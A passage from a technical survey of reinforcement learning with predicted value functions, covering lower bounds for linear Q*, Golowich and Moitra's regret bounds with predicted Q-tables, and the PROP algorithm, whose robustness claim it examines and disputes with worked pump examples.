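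In a one-step problem, by contrast, the expected reward is the Q-value, so the learner can estimate θ from a modest number of well-chosen samples. The natural way to handle more steps is to estimate the last step first and work backwards, using each estimate as the target for the step before. Weisz and colleagues show that the bound on the error then grows by a factor of about 2 + √(2d) per step, where d is the number of features. With 50 features the factor is 12, so after ten steps the bound is about 62 billion times the sampling error. Real errors may grow more slowly, but the lower bound implies that no method can avoid such growth on every problem.

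### Which assumptions bring the cost down

Both theorems describe the worst case, and modest changes to the assumptions can make the cost polynomial. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, studied one natural candidate, a fixed minimum gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in every state. Their results and the earlier ones they describe, together with those in Weisz and colleagues' paper, give the following picture for exactly linear features:

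| Linear in the features | How the learner gets data | Further assumption | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q* | Ordinary runs | No randomness at all | Polynomial |
| Q* | Simulator | None | Exponential |
| Q* | Simulator | Minimum gap | Polynomial |
| Q* | Ordinary runs | Minimum gap | Exponential |
| Q of every policy | Simulator | None | Polynomial |

In the first row, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm takes suboptimal actions at most d times over any number of runs because, without noise, each unexpected result determines one more of the d unknown numbers. The hard game of Weisz and colleagues is also deterministic except for the rewards at its last step, so noise in those rewards is enough to make the problem exponentially hard.

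The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the learner can start from any state. Wang and colleagues' hard case is a network of states in which every step has at least a 50 per cent chance of ending the run. The learner gains information only by playing a secret best action or by surviving to the last step, and a run has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving 30 steps. A simulator can start the agent at the last step, but a physical robot usually can't be started there. Wang and colleagues also prove that ordinary runs are enough if there is a minimum gap and either the randomness has low variance or the features have a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian.

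The result in the last row assumes much more than a linear Q*, but it tolerates small approximation errors. If d features represent every policy's Q-function to within ε, a simulator and polynomially many queries are enough for a loss of order √d × ε. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' tree because, with 17,000 features, √d is about 130, so an error of 0.1 allows a loss of order 13 when the maximum total reward is 1.

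The 2020 construction used a huge number of actions. Weisz and Szepesvári (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, report that the exponential bound holds even when the number of actions is only of order min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)), where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, both terms are 10. If the number of actions is fixed, however, the planner TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries in several versions of the problem, including one where both Q* and V* are linear in the features on the states that the agent can reach.

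Assuming linear Q-functions for some policies but not all does not help in general. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) study the problem of finding a policy nearly as good as the best in a given class, where every policy in the class has a linear Q-function. They prove that this is NP-hard for a class of greedy policies, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favor those with higher scores, it takes exponential time under a stronger but common assumption. These results limit computation rather than the number of samples, and they hold even with a simulator.

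Another solution is to ask an expert who knows the values. In *Reinforcement learning with value advice* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2015), the agent has limited access to an oracle for Q* and learns a policy from its answers. They demonstrated the method on three games, using estimates from a planning program in place of true values. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) concerns learners that have linear value functions and can return to earlier states. If the values are exactly linear in the features, a few answers could be enough, because d suitable Q-values determine θ. But if an untrusted expert gives wrong answers that are still linear in the features, the answers are consistent with each other, and the learner calculates a wrong θ with no sign of the error.

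### What an agent can check

Nobody can calculate ε without knowing the optimal values, as Singh and Yee acknowledge. An agent can instead test whether Q̃ satisfies the Bellman equation. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it calculates the temporal-difference error:

r + γ × (the largest Q̃(s′, a′) over actions a′) − Q̃(s, a)

If the expected value of this quantity is within δ of zero for every state and action, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that ε is at most 0.1 requires δ = 0.001. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about a million visits to the same state and action to measure their average that precisely, but in a large state space it may never see the same state twice.

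Checking only the visited states does expose overestimates. In the one-state example, the prediction for the poor action is 99.9, but each step gives 0.8 + 0.99 × 99.9 = 99.7. The temporal-difference error is about −0.2 at every step, so the agent can soon tell that something is wrong. More generally, for a greedy policy, the discounted sum of these errors along a run equals, on average, the total reward minus the value Q̃ predicted at the start. Later work on continuous spaces uses temporal-difference errors to decide how far to trust advice.

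Underestimates are harder to detect because the agent may never take the underestimated action. Suppose one leaf of the billion-leaf tree pays 0.5, and Q̃ predicts that reward along the path to it and zero everywhere else, so the agent goes there. Every temporal-difference error on the path is zero, whether or not some other leaf pays 1. To rule out a regret of 0.5, the agent would have to try all the other leaves. If the agent knew that Q̃ never underestimates the best action, the prediction at the start would be at least the optimal value, so its regret would be at most the difference between that prediction and its actual reward. Golowich and Moitra use a condition of this kind for finite tables.

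It is much easier to compare the greedy policy with a trusted baseline than with the optimum. If total rewards lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 738 independent runs are enough to estimate a policy's expected reward to within 5 with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of states. The agent can therefore find out whether following the advice clearly beats the baseline from the same starting conditions, but only by running the untrusted policy.

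## Predicted action values in finite tables, from 2021

An agent that repeats a task many times can correct some wrong predictions by trying the actions they describe. In 2021, Golowich and Moitra worked out how much predicted action values can improve learning compared with starting from scratch, and how much they can worsen it when they are useless. Their results apply to MDPs small enough to write out as a table.

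The environment has S states and A actions. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, for a total of T = KH steps. Rewards are undiscounted and lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. An adversary picks the starting state of each episode. Before the first episode, the agent receives a single table Q̃ with a predicted Q-value for every state, action and step. Practitioners had long started Q-learning from values learned on earlier tasks, but Golowich and Moitra describe that work as purely empirical.

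Here, consistency and robustness are both bounds on the total regret over K episodes. That regret cannot exceed T, so a bound above T guarantees nothing.

Without predictions, every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(H²SAT) on some MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph, shows that a known algorithm reaches this worst-case limit, usually called *minimax*, up to logarithmic factors. Predictions are therefore useful only if they reduce regret below this level.

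### One state and many arms

Golowich and Moitra begin with a bandit, an MDP with one state and one step per episode. Each action, or arm, pays a random reward with an unknown average, and the agent starts with one prediction per arm. Their algorithm has two phases:

1. For the first λT rounds, ignore the predictions. Pull the arm with the highest upper confidence limit, a standard method called UCB.
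2. In every later round, clip each prediction to its arm's current confidence interval, which means raising it to the lower limit if it is below and reducing it to the upper limit if it is above. Pull the arm with the highest clipped prediction.

The trust parameter λ lies between A/T and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust. The interval for an arm with N pulls is its average reward so far plus or minus √(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where δ = 1/(AT²).

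Clipping limits the loss from overrated arms. Suppose there are 100 arms and a million rounds. The best arm has an average reward of 0.7, as predicted, and another arm has an average reward of 0.5 but a prediction of 0.9. In the second phase, the agent pulls the overrated arm first. As the pulls accumulate, the arm's upper limit falls towards 0.5, and its clipped prediction falls too. After about 1,600 pulls, the clipped prediction drops below 0.7 and the agent switches to the best arm. Those pulls give about 320 less total reward than the same number of pulls of the best arm would have.

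Clipping alone does not help when the best arm's prediction is too low. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 0.7 but has a prediction of 0.1, while the second-best arm gives 0.6, as predicted. Without the first phase, the agent would pull the second-best arm in every round. Because that arm's rewards would match its prediction, the agent would never see a sign of the error, and it would lose 0.1 per round, or 100,000 in total. The first phase is meant to prevent this by giving the agent enough pulls of some good arm to raise that arm's lower limit. Clipping then raises the arm's prediction to at least that limit.

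If the predictions do not underrate the best arm, the regret is at most of order

√(GT) + √(λAT)

where G is the number of other arms whose prediction is at least as high as the best arm's true average. The second term is the cost of running UCB for λT rounds. The first is the cost of finding out about the G overrated arms. The agent never pulls any other arm in the second phase, because both its prediction and its lower limit are below what the best arm pays.

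Whatever the predictions are, the regret is at most of order

√(AT/λ)

If the first phase spreads its pulls evenly, each arm gets about λT/A of them, so its average is known only to within about √(A/(λT)). A wrong prediction can cause an undetected loss of that size in every later round, and multiplying by T gives the bound.

Take 100 arms, a million rounds, λ = 0.01 and five overrated arms, and ignore constants and logarithms. With good predictions the regret is about 2,236 + 1,000, or roughly 3,200. Without predictions it is √(AT) = 10,000. With bad predictions the guarantee is 100,000. Other values of λ give:

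| λ | Best arm not underrated, five arms overrated | Any predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5,400 | 31,600 |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,600 | 316,000 |

Below λ = 0.01 there is little left to gain, because most of the remaining regret comes from the overrated arms.

With the constants and logarithms from the proof, the worst-case bound for λ = 0.01 is about 9 million, although the agent cannot lose more than 1 million. The bound falls below T only once T reaches about 106 million rounds. Golowich and Moitra do not try to optimise logarithmic factors, so the algorithm may do much better than the bound.

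### Why the price is unavoidable for bandits

If no arm is overrated, the two bounds multiply to AT, so lowering the regret under good predictions raises the worst-case bound by the same factor. A rough argument shows that no algorithm can avoid this tradeoff. Suppose the predictions put one arm at 0.5 and all the others at 0.5 − ε. To keep the regret below R when these predictions are right, an algorithm can pull the other arms at most R/ε times in total, or about R/(εA) times each. Now suppose that one of those arms has a true value of 0.5 + ε. Detecting this takes about 1/ε² pulls of that arm. If ε is somewhat below A/R, the algorithm makes too few pulls and loses ε in almost every round, for a total regret of about AT/R. For R = 1,000 in the example, that is of order 100,000, in line with the guarantee.

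*Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for a learner that has old samples instead of predictions. Without a known limit on how far the old averages may differ from the new ones, the learner cannot outperform UCB by adjusting its reliance on the old samples as new data come in. If a limit is known, the paper's algorithm can outperform UCB by computing two upper bounds for each arm, one from the new data alone and one that also uses the old data and allows for the possible bias, and then using the smaller.

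A separate line of work gives the learner a new hint in every round. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026), an agent chooses among K candidate policies and gets a hint at every turn of a task, but sees only the task's total reward. In the worst case, any learner's regret is at least of order √(KV), where V bounds the total error of the hints. Golowich and Moitra explain why earlier results of this type do not cover their bandit setting. When rewards are random, the hints would have to match the noise in each reward, whereas their algorithm needs only one prediction per arm that is close to that arm's average reward.

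### Distillation and the fooling set

For MDPs, Golowich and Moitra call Q̃ a distillation of Q* if, in every state and at every step, the prediction for the best action is at least its true Q-value. Predictions for other actions can be anything. An approximate version with error ε requires each state to have some action for which the loss from taking it, plus the amount by which Q̃ underestimates its value, is at most ε.

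The fooling set F contains the entries of the table that can mislead the agent even when Q̃ is a distillation. An entry belongs to F if its prediction is higher than the true value of the best action in that state, or equal to it for an action that is not the best. An action can therefore be badly overrated without being in the fooling set, as in this state, where the best action is worth 8:

| Action | True Q-value | Prediction | In the fooling set? |
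| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 8 | 8 | No |
| b | 7 | 0 | No |
| c | 3 | 7.5 | No |
| d | 2 | 8.5 | Yes |

The error for b is seven units, but it never matters because the agent has no reason to take b. The error for c is 4.5 units and still leaves c below a. If the prediction for a were 9, a would be in the fooling set. This would do no harm in this state, but every earlier action that leads here would look too good.

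Golowich and Moitra use a simple bandit to show why the distillation condition is necessary. The best arm has a mean reward of 1 and the others have 1 − Δ, where Δ is smaller than 1/A. The first table of predictions gives every arm the value 1 − Δ. Only the best arm's entry is wrong, and only by Δ, but the table does not show which arm is best. Any algorithm therefore has a regret of at least order A/Δ, the same as without predictions. In the second table, the only wrong entry is for an arm that is not the best, and it can be wrong by any amount. Their algorithm then has a regret of order 1/Δ. For A = 100 arms and Δ = 0.005, this is 200 instead of 20,000 over a long enough run. However, this requires setting λ = A/T, where the worst-case bound equals T and so offers no protection.

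The number of wrong entries and the average size of the errors are poor measures of a table's quality, because the agent finds out about overrated actions by taking them but may never try an underrated one.

A designer who knows a bound on the errors can exploit this asymmetry. If no prediction in a bandit is off by more than 0.05, adding 0.05 to all of them guarantees that the best arm is not underrated, but any arm within 0.1 of the best can then be in the fooling set. In an MDP, the same adjustment does more harm because it also pushes the best action of almost every state above its true value and into F.

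### The theorem for MDPs

For λ between SAH⁴/T and 1, the main theorem has two parts. Logarithmic factors are left out:

- If Q̃ is a distillation of Q*, the regret is at most of order √(λSATH¹⁰) + √(|F|TH⁵).
- For any Q̃ at all, the regret is at most of order √(SATH¹⁰/λ).

Apart from the powers of H, these are the bandit bounds with SA in place of A and the size of the fooling set in place of G. A designer who is certain that Q̃ is a distillation can set λ to zero. This removes the first term, so the regret depends only on F, but it also removes any protection against bad predictions.

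Because the powers of H are large, the first part beats the √(H²SAT) that is possible without predictions only if λ is below 1/H⁸ and |F| is below SA/H³. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, λ must be below one in 100 million, and fewer than 10 of the table's 100,000 entries can be in the fooling set. Since λ must also be at least SAH⁴/T, the agent needs more than 10¹⁶ steps. Golowich and Moitra say that they did not try to reduce the powers of H, and a sharper analysis might loosen these requirements greatly. The paper contains no experiments to show when the algorithm starts to help in practice.

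They also prove bounds that depend on the gaps, where a gap is the difference in Q-value between the best action and another action in the same state. When all gaps are large, an agent needs few visits to tell the actions apart, and its regret stops growing like √T. The full theorem replaces √(λSAT) with the smaller of √(λSAT) and the sum of 1/gap over all suboptimal entries, again ignoring H. The worst-case bound is this smaller quantity divided by λ.

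If SA = 100, T is a million and λ = 0.01, exact predictions give a regret of at most about 1,000, however small the gaps. If the predictions are worthless but every gap is close to 1, the sum is about 100 and the worst-case guarantee is 10,000 instead of 100,000. Golowich and Moitra use a similar example and state a regret of order SA, here 100, for exact predictions, but their theorem implies this only if the gaps are also large.

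A user who does not know the gaps cannot tell how much worst-case regret a given λ allows. A second theorem therefore lets the user set the largest acceptable worst-case regret directly. The algorithm chooses λ to keep regret within a constant factor of that limit, provided the limit is no smaller than the worst-case regret it would need to allow without trusting the predictions. This version also handles states with several equally good actions, whereas the first theorem assumes a single best action in each state or a known minimum gap.

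### Why exploration has to end state by state

Pulling an arm in a bandit shows what the arm is worth, but in an MDP the reward that follows an action also depends on the agent's later choices, which wrong predictions influence too.

Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. The right-hand room is worth 0.6. The left-hand room has two actions, p worth 0.2 and q worth 0.9, so going left is worth 0.9. The table has the correct value for p but puts q at 0.1. An agent that explores only its first choice goes left several times and takes p each time, because the table ranks p above q. It accurately measures the return from going left and then taking p, which is 0.2, but wrongly concludes that going right is better. It then earns 0.3 less than it could in every later episode.

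The agent therefore has to explore inside the left-hand room too, and a fixed exploration phase at the start does not guarantee this. The agent may rarely reach some states during that phase, and the adversary can avoid a starting state until the phase is over. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm, QLearningPreds, decides separately for each state and step when to stop exploring.

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for every Q-value and updates them by Q-learning. When an action's upper limit falls below the highest lower limit in the same state, the algorithm discards that action permanently. While a state is in its exploration phase, the agent takes the remaining action with the widest gap between its limits. Afterwards, it takes the remaining action with the highest refined prediction, or the one with the highest lower limit if that limit is larger than the prediction.

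The refined predictions start at Q̃ and can only fall, either through clipping to the upper limit or through a running estimate that adds up the reward just received, the refined value of the next state and an allowance for chance. The running estimate passes corrections back to earlier steps. Suppose the left-hand room contained only p, and the table put both p and going left at 0.9. The agent would go left and take p until the refined prediction for p fell towards 0.2. The estimate for going left would start to fall only then, and the agent would eventually go right. In a longer task, an error near the end can distort the predictions for many earlier steps, and the correction has to pass back through all of them.

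The algorithm ends a state's exploration phase when the state's remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold. One part of this uncertainty shrinks with the number of visits to the state, and the other is the average uncertainty of the states that followed, so exploration continues while those later states are still poorly known. Uncertainty adds up from later steps to earlier ones, so the threshold is higher for earlier steps, by a factor of at most about 55.

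The threshold also gives the worst-case guarantee. If the user will accept a regret of 𝓡, the algorithm sets the basic threshold to 𝓡/(KH). Once the algorithm stops exploring in a state, even the worst remaining action there loses only about that much, whatever the predictions are. Over K episodes of H steps, these losses add up to order 𝓡.

To prove the bound for good predictions, Golowich and Moitra first show that, at each of the H steps, the agent explores in at most a fraction λ of the episodes, or SAH³ episodes if that is more. They then show that if the agent takes a clearly suboptimal action after exploration, the corresponding entry must be in the fooling set. Only those entries contribute to the second term of the bound.

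### When the table is too large

Every bound with a worst-case guarantee depends on S, the number of states, because the agent learns about each table entry separately. Correcting a prediction in one state gives the agent no information about a nearly identical neighboring state.

A robot arm with seven joints, each described by 10 positions and 10 speeds, has 10¹⁴ states. With 10 actions, SA is 10¹⁵. Even if we ignore H and set λ = 1, the worst-case bound √(SAT/λ) is larger than T until the agent has taken 10¹⁵ steps, which would take more than 30,000 years at 1,000 steps per second. A finer grid increases the bound, and with continuous states it is infinite.

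Trusting the predictions completely (λ = 0) does not solve the problem. The bound then depends only on the fooling set, but that set still has a billion entries if it contains just one in a million of the table's entries. The approximate version of the theorem ignores small errors, but it adds a term of order 4ε(H + 1)HT to the regret. With H = 10, this term exceeds T once ε exceeds about 0.0023, on a scale where Q-values can reach 10.

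In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the number of states that count toward the regret. They write that the regret in Golowich and Moitra's approach always scales at least with the number of states. This is true whenever the algorithm keeps a worst-case guarantee, but not when λ = 0. Gupta and Zhai's agent receives a predicted value Ṽ for each state, rather than for each action, and a factor β such that the true optimal value is never more than βṼ. Like distillation, this condition means that Ṽ cannot severely underestimate the true value.

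Suppose the optimal value in the current state is 9, and a door leads to a room with Ṽ = 3.5. If β = 2, the room is worth at most 7, so the agent can rule out the room and everything reachable only through that door. It has to try the door often enough to learn where it leads, but it doesn't need to explore beyond it. The main term of the regret bound then counts only the remaining states. If β = 3, the limit is 10.5, so the agent cannot rule out the room.

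Gupta and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, using true values multiplied by random factors as predictions. Their method had lower regret than UCBVI, a standard algorithm without predictions. The gain was largest in a maze where the agent started in the middle of a long corridor and could rule out one half. It was much smaller when the agent started at one end, because there was no half to rule out. Performance changed little between β = 1.2 and β = 1.5 but fell for very large β. Letting the agent choose β from a list of candidates during the run gave similar results unless the true β was large.

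A value for the factor β still has to be obtained. *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Reboul and Halconruy, 2025) computes separate upper and lower bounds on the optimal values from a set of recorded episodes. The recordings are then discarded, and the agent uses only the bounds to limit its estimates and decide how much to explore each state. In simulations on small tables, this reduced regret compared with both UCBVI and the method of Gupta and colleagues. The recordings have to cover every state, and the theory assumes that the bounds are correct with high probability.

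Neither of these methods protects against arbitrary predictions the way Golowich and Moitra's exploration phase does. If the best action is worth 0.7 but its upper bound is wrongly set at 0.5, the agent's estimate will stay at or below 0.5 however often it tries the action, so it will end up choosing an alternative worth 0.6. Reboul and Halconruy assume such an error is unlikely. Choosing β online helps only if the list contains a value large enough to correct the error.

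The usual way to remove S from a regret bound is function approximation. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives an algorithm for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. Its regret is of order Hd√T, however many states there are. This linearity assumption is much stronger than a linear Q*, which Weisz and colleagues proved is not enough for efficient learning in general. The algorithm uses no predictions, and there seems to be no published version of Golowich and Moitra's theorem for this setting. One obstacle is that the size of the fooling set depends on the number of individual wrong entries, and when all predictions share the same d weights, a single wrong weight can change the prediction in every state.

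In 2023, Li and colleagues proved guarantees for predicted Q-values in continuous spaces using a different method. Their agent has only a single run, and a trusted baseline policy protects it from bad predictions instead of exploration.

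## Value predictions in continuous spaces, from 2023

Li and colleagues call their 2023 algorithm PROP, short for projection pursuit policy. Its bounds do not depend on the number of states, so they also apply when states and actions are continuous. Costs and transition probabilities may change at any of the T steps, and the agent observes only the cost it just incurred and the next state. Consistency and robustness are again upper bounds on the ratio of expected costs, J(π)/J*.

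Li and colleagues conclude that value estimates remove the tradeoff. According to their main theorem, an agent given the estimates matches the optimum when they are right and does about as well as the baseline when they are wrong. A few small examples show that the published rule does not always meet this guarantee.

### Staying near a trusted action

At each step, PROP does the following:

1. Find the advised action ũ, which has the lowest predicted cost Q̃ in the current state.
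2. Find the baseline's action ū and the distance η between ū and ũ.
3. Choose a radius R.
4. Take the action nearest to ũ that lies within distance R of ū.

The agent follows the advice if R is at least η and the baseline if R is zero. For values in between, it starts from ū and moves a distance R towards ũ. The agent could instead take the action with the lowest Q̃ inside the ball, and Li and colleagues' consistency bound would still hold. They prefer projection because it is much easier to compute when Q̃ is not convex.

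With black-box advice, the agent sees only ũ, and the radius is

R = λη

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and a larger λ means more trust. The agent therefore always goes the same fraction of the way from the baseline to the advice.

Take a pump with a setting u between 0 and 1. Each step costs 1 + 4u, and the setting has no effect on later steps. The best setting is 0, at a cost of 1. The baseline always chooses 0.1, at a cost of 1.4. Since the optimal cost is 1 per step, the costs below are also the ratios to the optimum:

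| λ | Setting, right advice (ũ = 0) | Cost | Setting, wrong advice (ũ = 1) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 1.3 | 0.325 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 1.1 | 0.775 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each increase of 0.25 in λ saves 0.1 if the advice is right and costs 0.9 if it is wrong.

The 2022 theorem showed that a fixed mixture of two controllers can make a linear system unstable. In the 2023 setting, the action space has a limited size, D, so the advice can never be very far from the baseline. Li and colleagues had objected to a similar restriction a year earlier.

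### A baseline that forgets disturbances

Limiting the harm from bad advice requires knowing how long the effects of a single bad action last. Li and colleagues require the effects of a disturbance to fade under the baseline, a condition they call Wasserstein robustness. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single point, it is the distance between the two points.

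Suppose the baseline takes over from two starting points, each a state and an action, that are at most D apart. After k steps, the distance between the two runs must be at most s(k) times the initial distance, and the sum s(0) + s(1) + s(2) + … must stay below a constant C however long the runs are.

The cart from the section on linear control is an example. Its next position is x + u + w, and the regulator sets u = −x/2. If the agent pushes too hard by 1 at one step, the next position is off by 1 and the regulator's next action by 0.5, a total of 1.5. Both errors then halve with every step. Including the original error of 1, the total is 1 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 4, so C = 4.

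Li and colleagues also assume that costs are Lipschitz, so a unit change in the state or action changes a step's cost by at most a constant L. One deviation of size R then adds at most LCR to the total cost. The proof compares pairs of runs that switch to the baseline one step apart, so the runs in each pair differ by only one deviation. Adding up these differences shows that PROP's total cost exceeds the baseline's by at most LC times the sum of the radii. Quadratic costs are not Lipschitz over an unlimited range, but for linear systems with bounded disturbances and radii, Li and colleagues prove that the state stays in a bounded region, and quadratic costs are Lipschitz there.

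This is a strong condition. Every action is within about D of the baseline's, so the condition implies that no policy can cost more than about LCD per step above the baseline. It excludes the powers-of-two family from the work on metrical task systems, and robots that cannot get up after a fall.

Two kinds of baseline satisfy the condition. One is model predictive control in a linear system that some controller can stabilise, if it plans far enough ahead and assumes zero disturbances. The other is a policy in a finite MDP that, at each step, has at least probability p of moving from any state to any state. With S states, s(k) is then 2(1 − Sp)^(k − 1). For 10 states and p = 0.05, the terms from k = 1 onwards sum to 4. A robot with 1,000 states usually cannot reach most of them in one step, but Li and colleagues note that a similar result holds if it can reach all of them within a fixed number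 of steps.

### What the black-box theorems cover

Theorem 5.1 limits PROP's expected regret under the black-box rule to the smaller of

O(ε + (1 − λ)DT) and O((ROB − 1 + λD)T)

where ROB is the baseline's own worst-case ratio. For each step, ε adds the largest error in Q̃ over all states and actions to the largest error in the predicted value of a state.

Dividing by J* gives Theorem 5.2, under which PROP has a consistency of 1 + O((1 − λ)D) and a robustness of ROB + O(λD). For the pump, the exact figures are 1.4 − 0.4λ and 1.4 + 3.6λ, which have the same form. The division is valid only if J* grows in proportion to T. Li and colleagues list positive costs as an assumption but not this growth, so a task whose costs approach zero, such as bringing a pole to rest, would need a separate argument.

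Theorem 5.3 shows that, under the black-box rule, PROP cannot have both a consistency of 1 + o((1 − λ)D) and a robustness of ROB + o(λD), where o(·) means a term of strictly smaller order. A finer analysis of the same rule therefore would not improve the orders in Theorem 5.2. The paper's introduction and appendix swap the two orders, but the version given here fits both Theorem 5.2 and the last inequality in the proof.

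This theorem covers one rule with a fixed λ. Li and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that value advice "provably improves what can be obtained solely with black-box advice". But an agent with black-box advice still observes its costs. In the pump example, it could try the advised setting once at a cost of 5, try the baseline once at a cost of 1.4, and then stay with the baseline. Its ratio approaches 1.4 if the advice is wrong and 1 if it is right, so in a long run it does better than every fixed λ.

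This is easy with the pump because its costs never change. When costs vary over time, a low cost at one step may only mean that conditions were easy, and when actions have delayed effects, the agent has to try each policy for longer. Nobody seems to have proved how well the best black-box method can do under PROP's assumptions.

### A radius that depends on past errors

With grey-box advice, the agent can compute temporal-difference errors. In terms of costs and without a discount, the error for step s is

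δₛ = the cost just incurred + the lowest Q̃ in the new state − the Q̃ of the action just taken

A positive δₛ means that the last step turned out worse than predicted. An exact version would average over all possible next states, but the agent does not know their probabilities, so it uses the state that actually followed. The radius is

R = η − (β/L_Q) × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₜ), or 0 if that is negative

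where L_Q is the most that Q̃ can change per unit change in the action. This is why the advice has to be Lipschitz in the action. The designer sets β, and a larger β makes the agent react more strongly to errors.

Suppose the pump runs for 100 steps and the advice has the settings backwards:

Q̃ = steps left + 4(1 − u)

It predicts that setting 1 is best and will cost 1 per step, or 100 in total. Here L_Q = 4, and let β = 0.5. At the first step the radius is 0.9, so the agent chooses setting 1 and incurs a cost of 5. The predicted remaining cost is now 99, so δ₁ = 5 + 99 − 100 = 4. The radius falls to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the agent next chooses setting 0.5.

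According to Theorem 5.4, PROP is 1-consistent and (ROB + o(1))-robust for some β > 0, where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. If this were true, the agent would no longer have to trade off consistency against robustness.

The argument for consistency again splits the total regret into each step's difference in Q* between the action taken and the best one. Li and colleagues bound each difference by

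L_Q × (η − R) + μ

where η − R counts only when it is positive, and μ is the error in the predicted value of the state minus the error in the predicted value of the action taken. If Q̃ is exact, μ is zero and the temporal-difference errors average zero. The radius then equals η on average, which suggests that the agent follows the optimal advice throughout.

The idea behind robustness is that harmful advice keeps producing positive errors, which shrink the radius to zero, so the agent ends up following the baseline. The effects of disturbances fade under the baseline, so the steps before that point add only a limited cost, which becomes negligible over a long run.

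### Advice that overestimates every cost

The rule adds up signed errors, so positive and negative ones cancel. While the agent follows the advice, it is acting greedily, so the sum again compares actual with predicted costs:

the cost so far + the predicted remaining cost − the total cost predicted at the start

If the first prediction was far too high, the agent can perform badly for the whole run and the sum will still be negative.

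Take the same pump with advice that has the settings backwards and also expects every step to be very expensive:

Q̃ = 10 × steps left + 4(1 − u)

The advice predicts a total cost of 1,000. After ten steps at setting 1, the agent has incurred a cost of 50 and the predicted remaining cost is 900, so the sum is 50 + 900 − 1,000 = −50. With β = 0.5, the radius has grown to 7.15, more than the 0.9 needed to follow the advice completely. The agent chooses setting 1 for all 100 steps, for a total cost of 500, compared with 140 for the baseline and 100 for the optimal policy. A larger β does not help, because it increases the radius further.

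This example meets all the conditions of Theorem 5.4. The costs are positive and Lipschitz, the advice is Lipschitz, and disturbances stop affecting the baseline at once because the pump's settings have no later effects. Even so, the ratio is 5 rather than about 1.4, however long the run is.

The proof in the appendix also uses a constant bound, Δ, on the error of Q̃ at every step. Li and colleagues derive this bound from their assumption about costs, but that assumption does not limit the predictions. The sum in the proof also starts one step earlier than the sum in the rule. The extra term is the error in the first predicted value, which the agent cannot calculate without knowing Q*. In the pump example, that error is 900.

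If Δ does exist, it limits how much regret an overestimate can hide. In a problem without randomness, the regret so far is the agent's sum, plus the error in the first predicted value, minus the error in the current one. So while the agent follows the advice and the sum is at or below zero, its regret is at most 2Δ.

Li and Sun (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution-Aware Electric Vehicle Charging*, apply the same rule to car chargers and state the missing conditions. They assume that the error in Q̃ grows more slowly than T and that J* grows at least in proportion to T. The first assumption allows larger errors than a constant Δ does, but it is still demanding. Total costs grow like T, so advice with an error of one per cent of the total would violate it, however accurate the advice seemed in practice.

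### Why bounded errors are not enough

The first backwards advice for the pump, which predicted a total cost of 100, is never wrong by more than 4. After one step, the radius fell to 0.4 and the agent chose setting 0.5, which costs 3. The advice predicted this cost exactly, as 1 for the step plus a penalty of 2 for not choosing setting 1. The new temporal-difference error is therefore zero, so the sum stays at 4 and the radius at 0.4. The agent then chooses setting 0.5 for the rest of the run, and its total cost is 302, more than twice the baseline's 140.

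A stronger reaction does not solve the problem. With β = 10, the radius drops to zero after the first step and the agent switches to the baseline. The baseline's setting costs 1.4, but the advice predicted 4.6, so the error is −3.2 and the baseline's unexpectedly low cost counts in favour of the advice. After two such steps the sum is negative, and the agent goes back to setting 1.

The same happens on average for every β. At setting u, the error is 8u − 4, and the sum can never fall below −3.2, because the agent follows the advice whenever the sum is at or below zero. Over a long run, the average setting is therefore at least about 0.5 and the average cost at least about 3. The robustness part of Theorem 5.4 is false for the rule as printed, even if the errors are bounded. The proof uses a β large enough to bring the radius to zero once the sum first becomes positive, but then wrongly assumes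 that the agent stays with the baseline. Li and Sun's proof relies on the same argument.

The rule works as intended when the advice does not exaggerate how bad the baseline is. If the penalty in Q̃ were 0.1(1 − u) instead of 4(1 − u), the predicted cost of the baseline's setting would be 1.09, below the actual cost of 1.4. The sum would then keep rising while the baseline was in control, and the agent would never return to the advice.

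A simple repair would be to follow the advice fully until the sum passes a threshold and then switch permanently to the baseline, much like the simple 2021 rule for disturbance forecasts. For the pump, the cost would be 5 once and 1.4 per step afterwards, or 143.6 in total. In general, with errors below Δ and no randomness, the regret at the time of the switch would be at most about the threshold plus 2Δ. If J* grows with T and the baseline's ratio also holds from whatever state the agent has reached by then, the final ratio would approach ROB or better.

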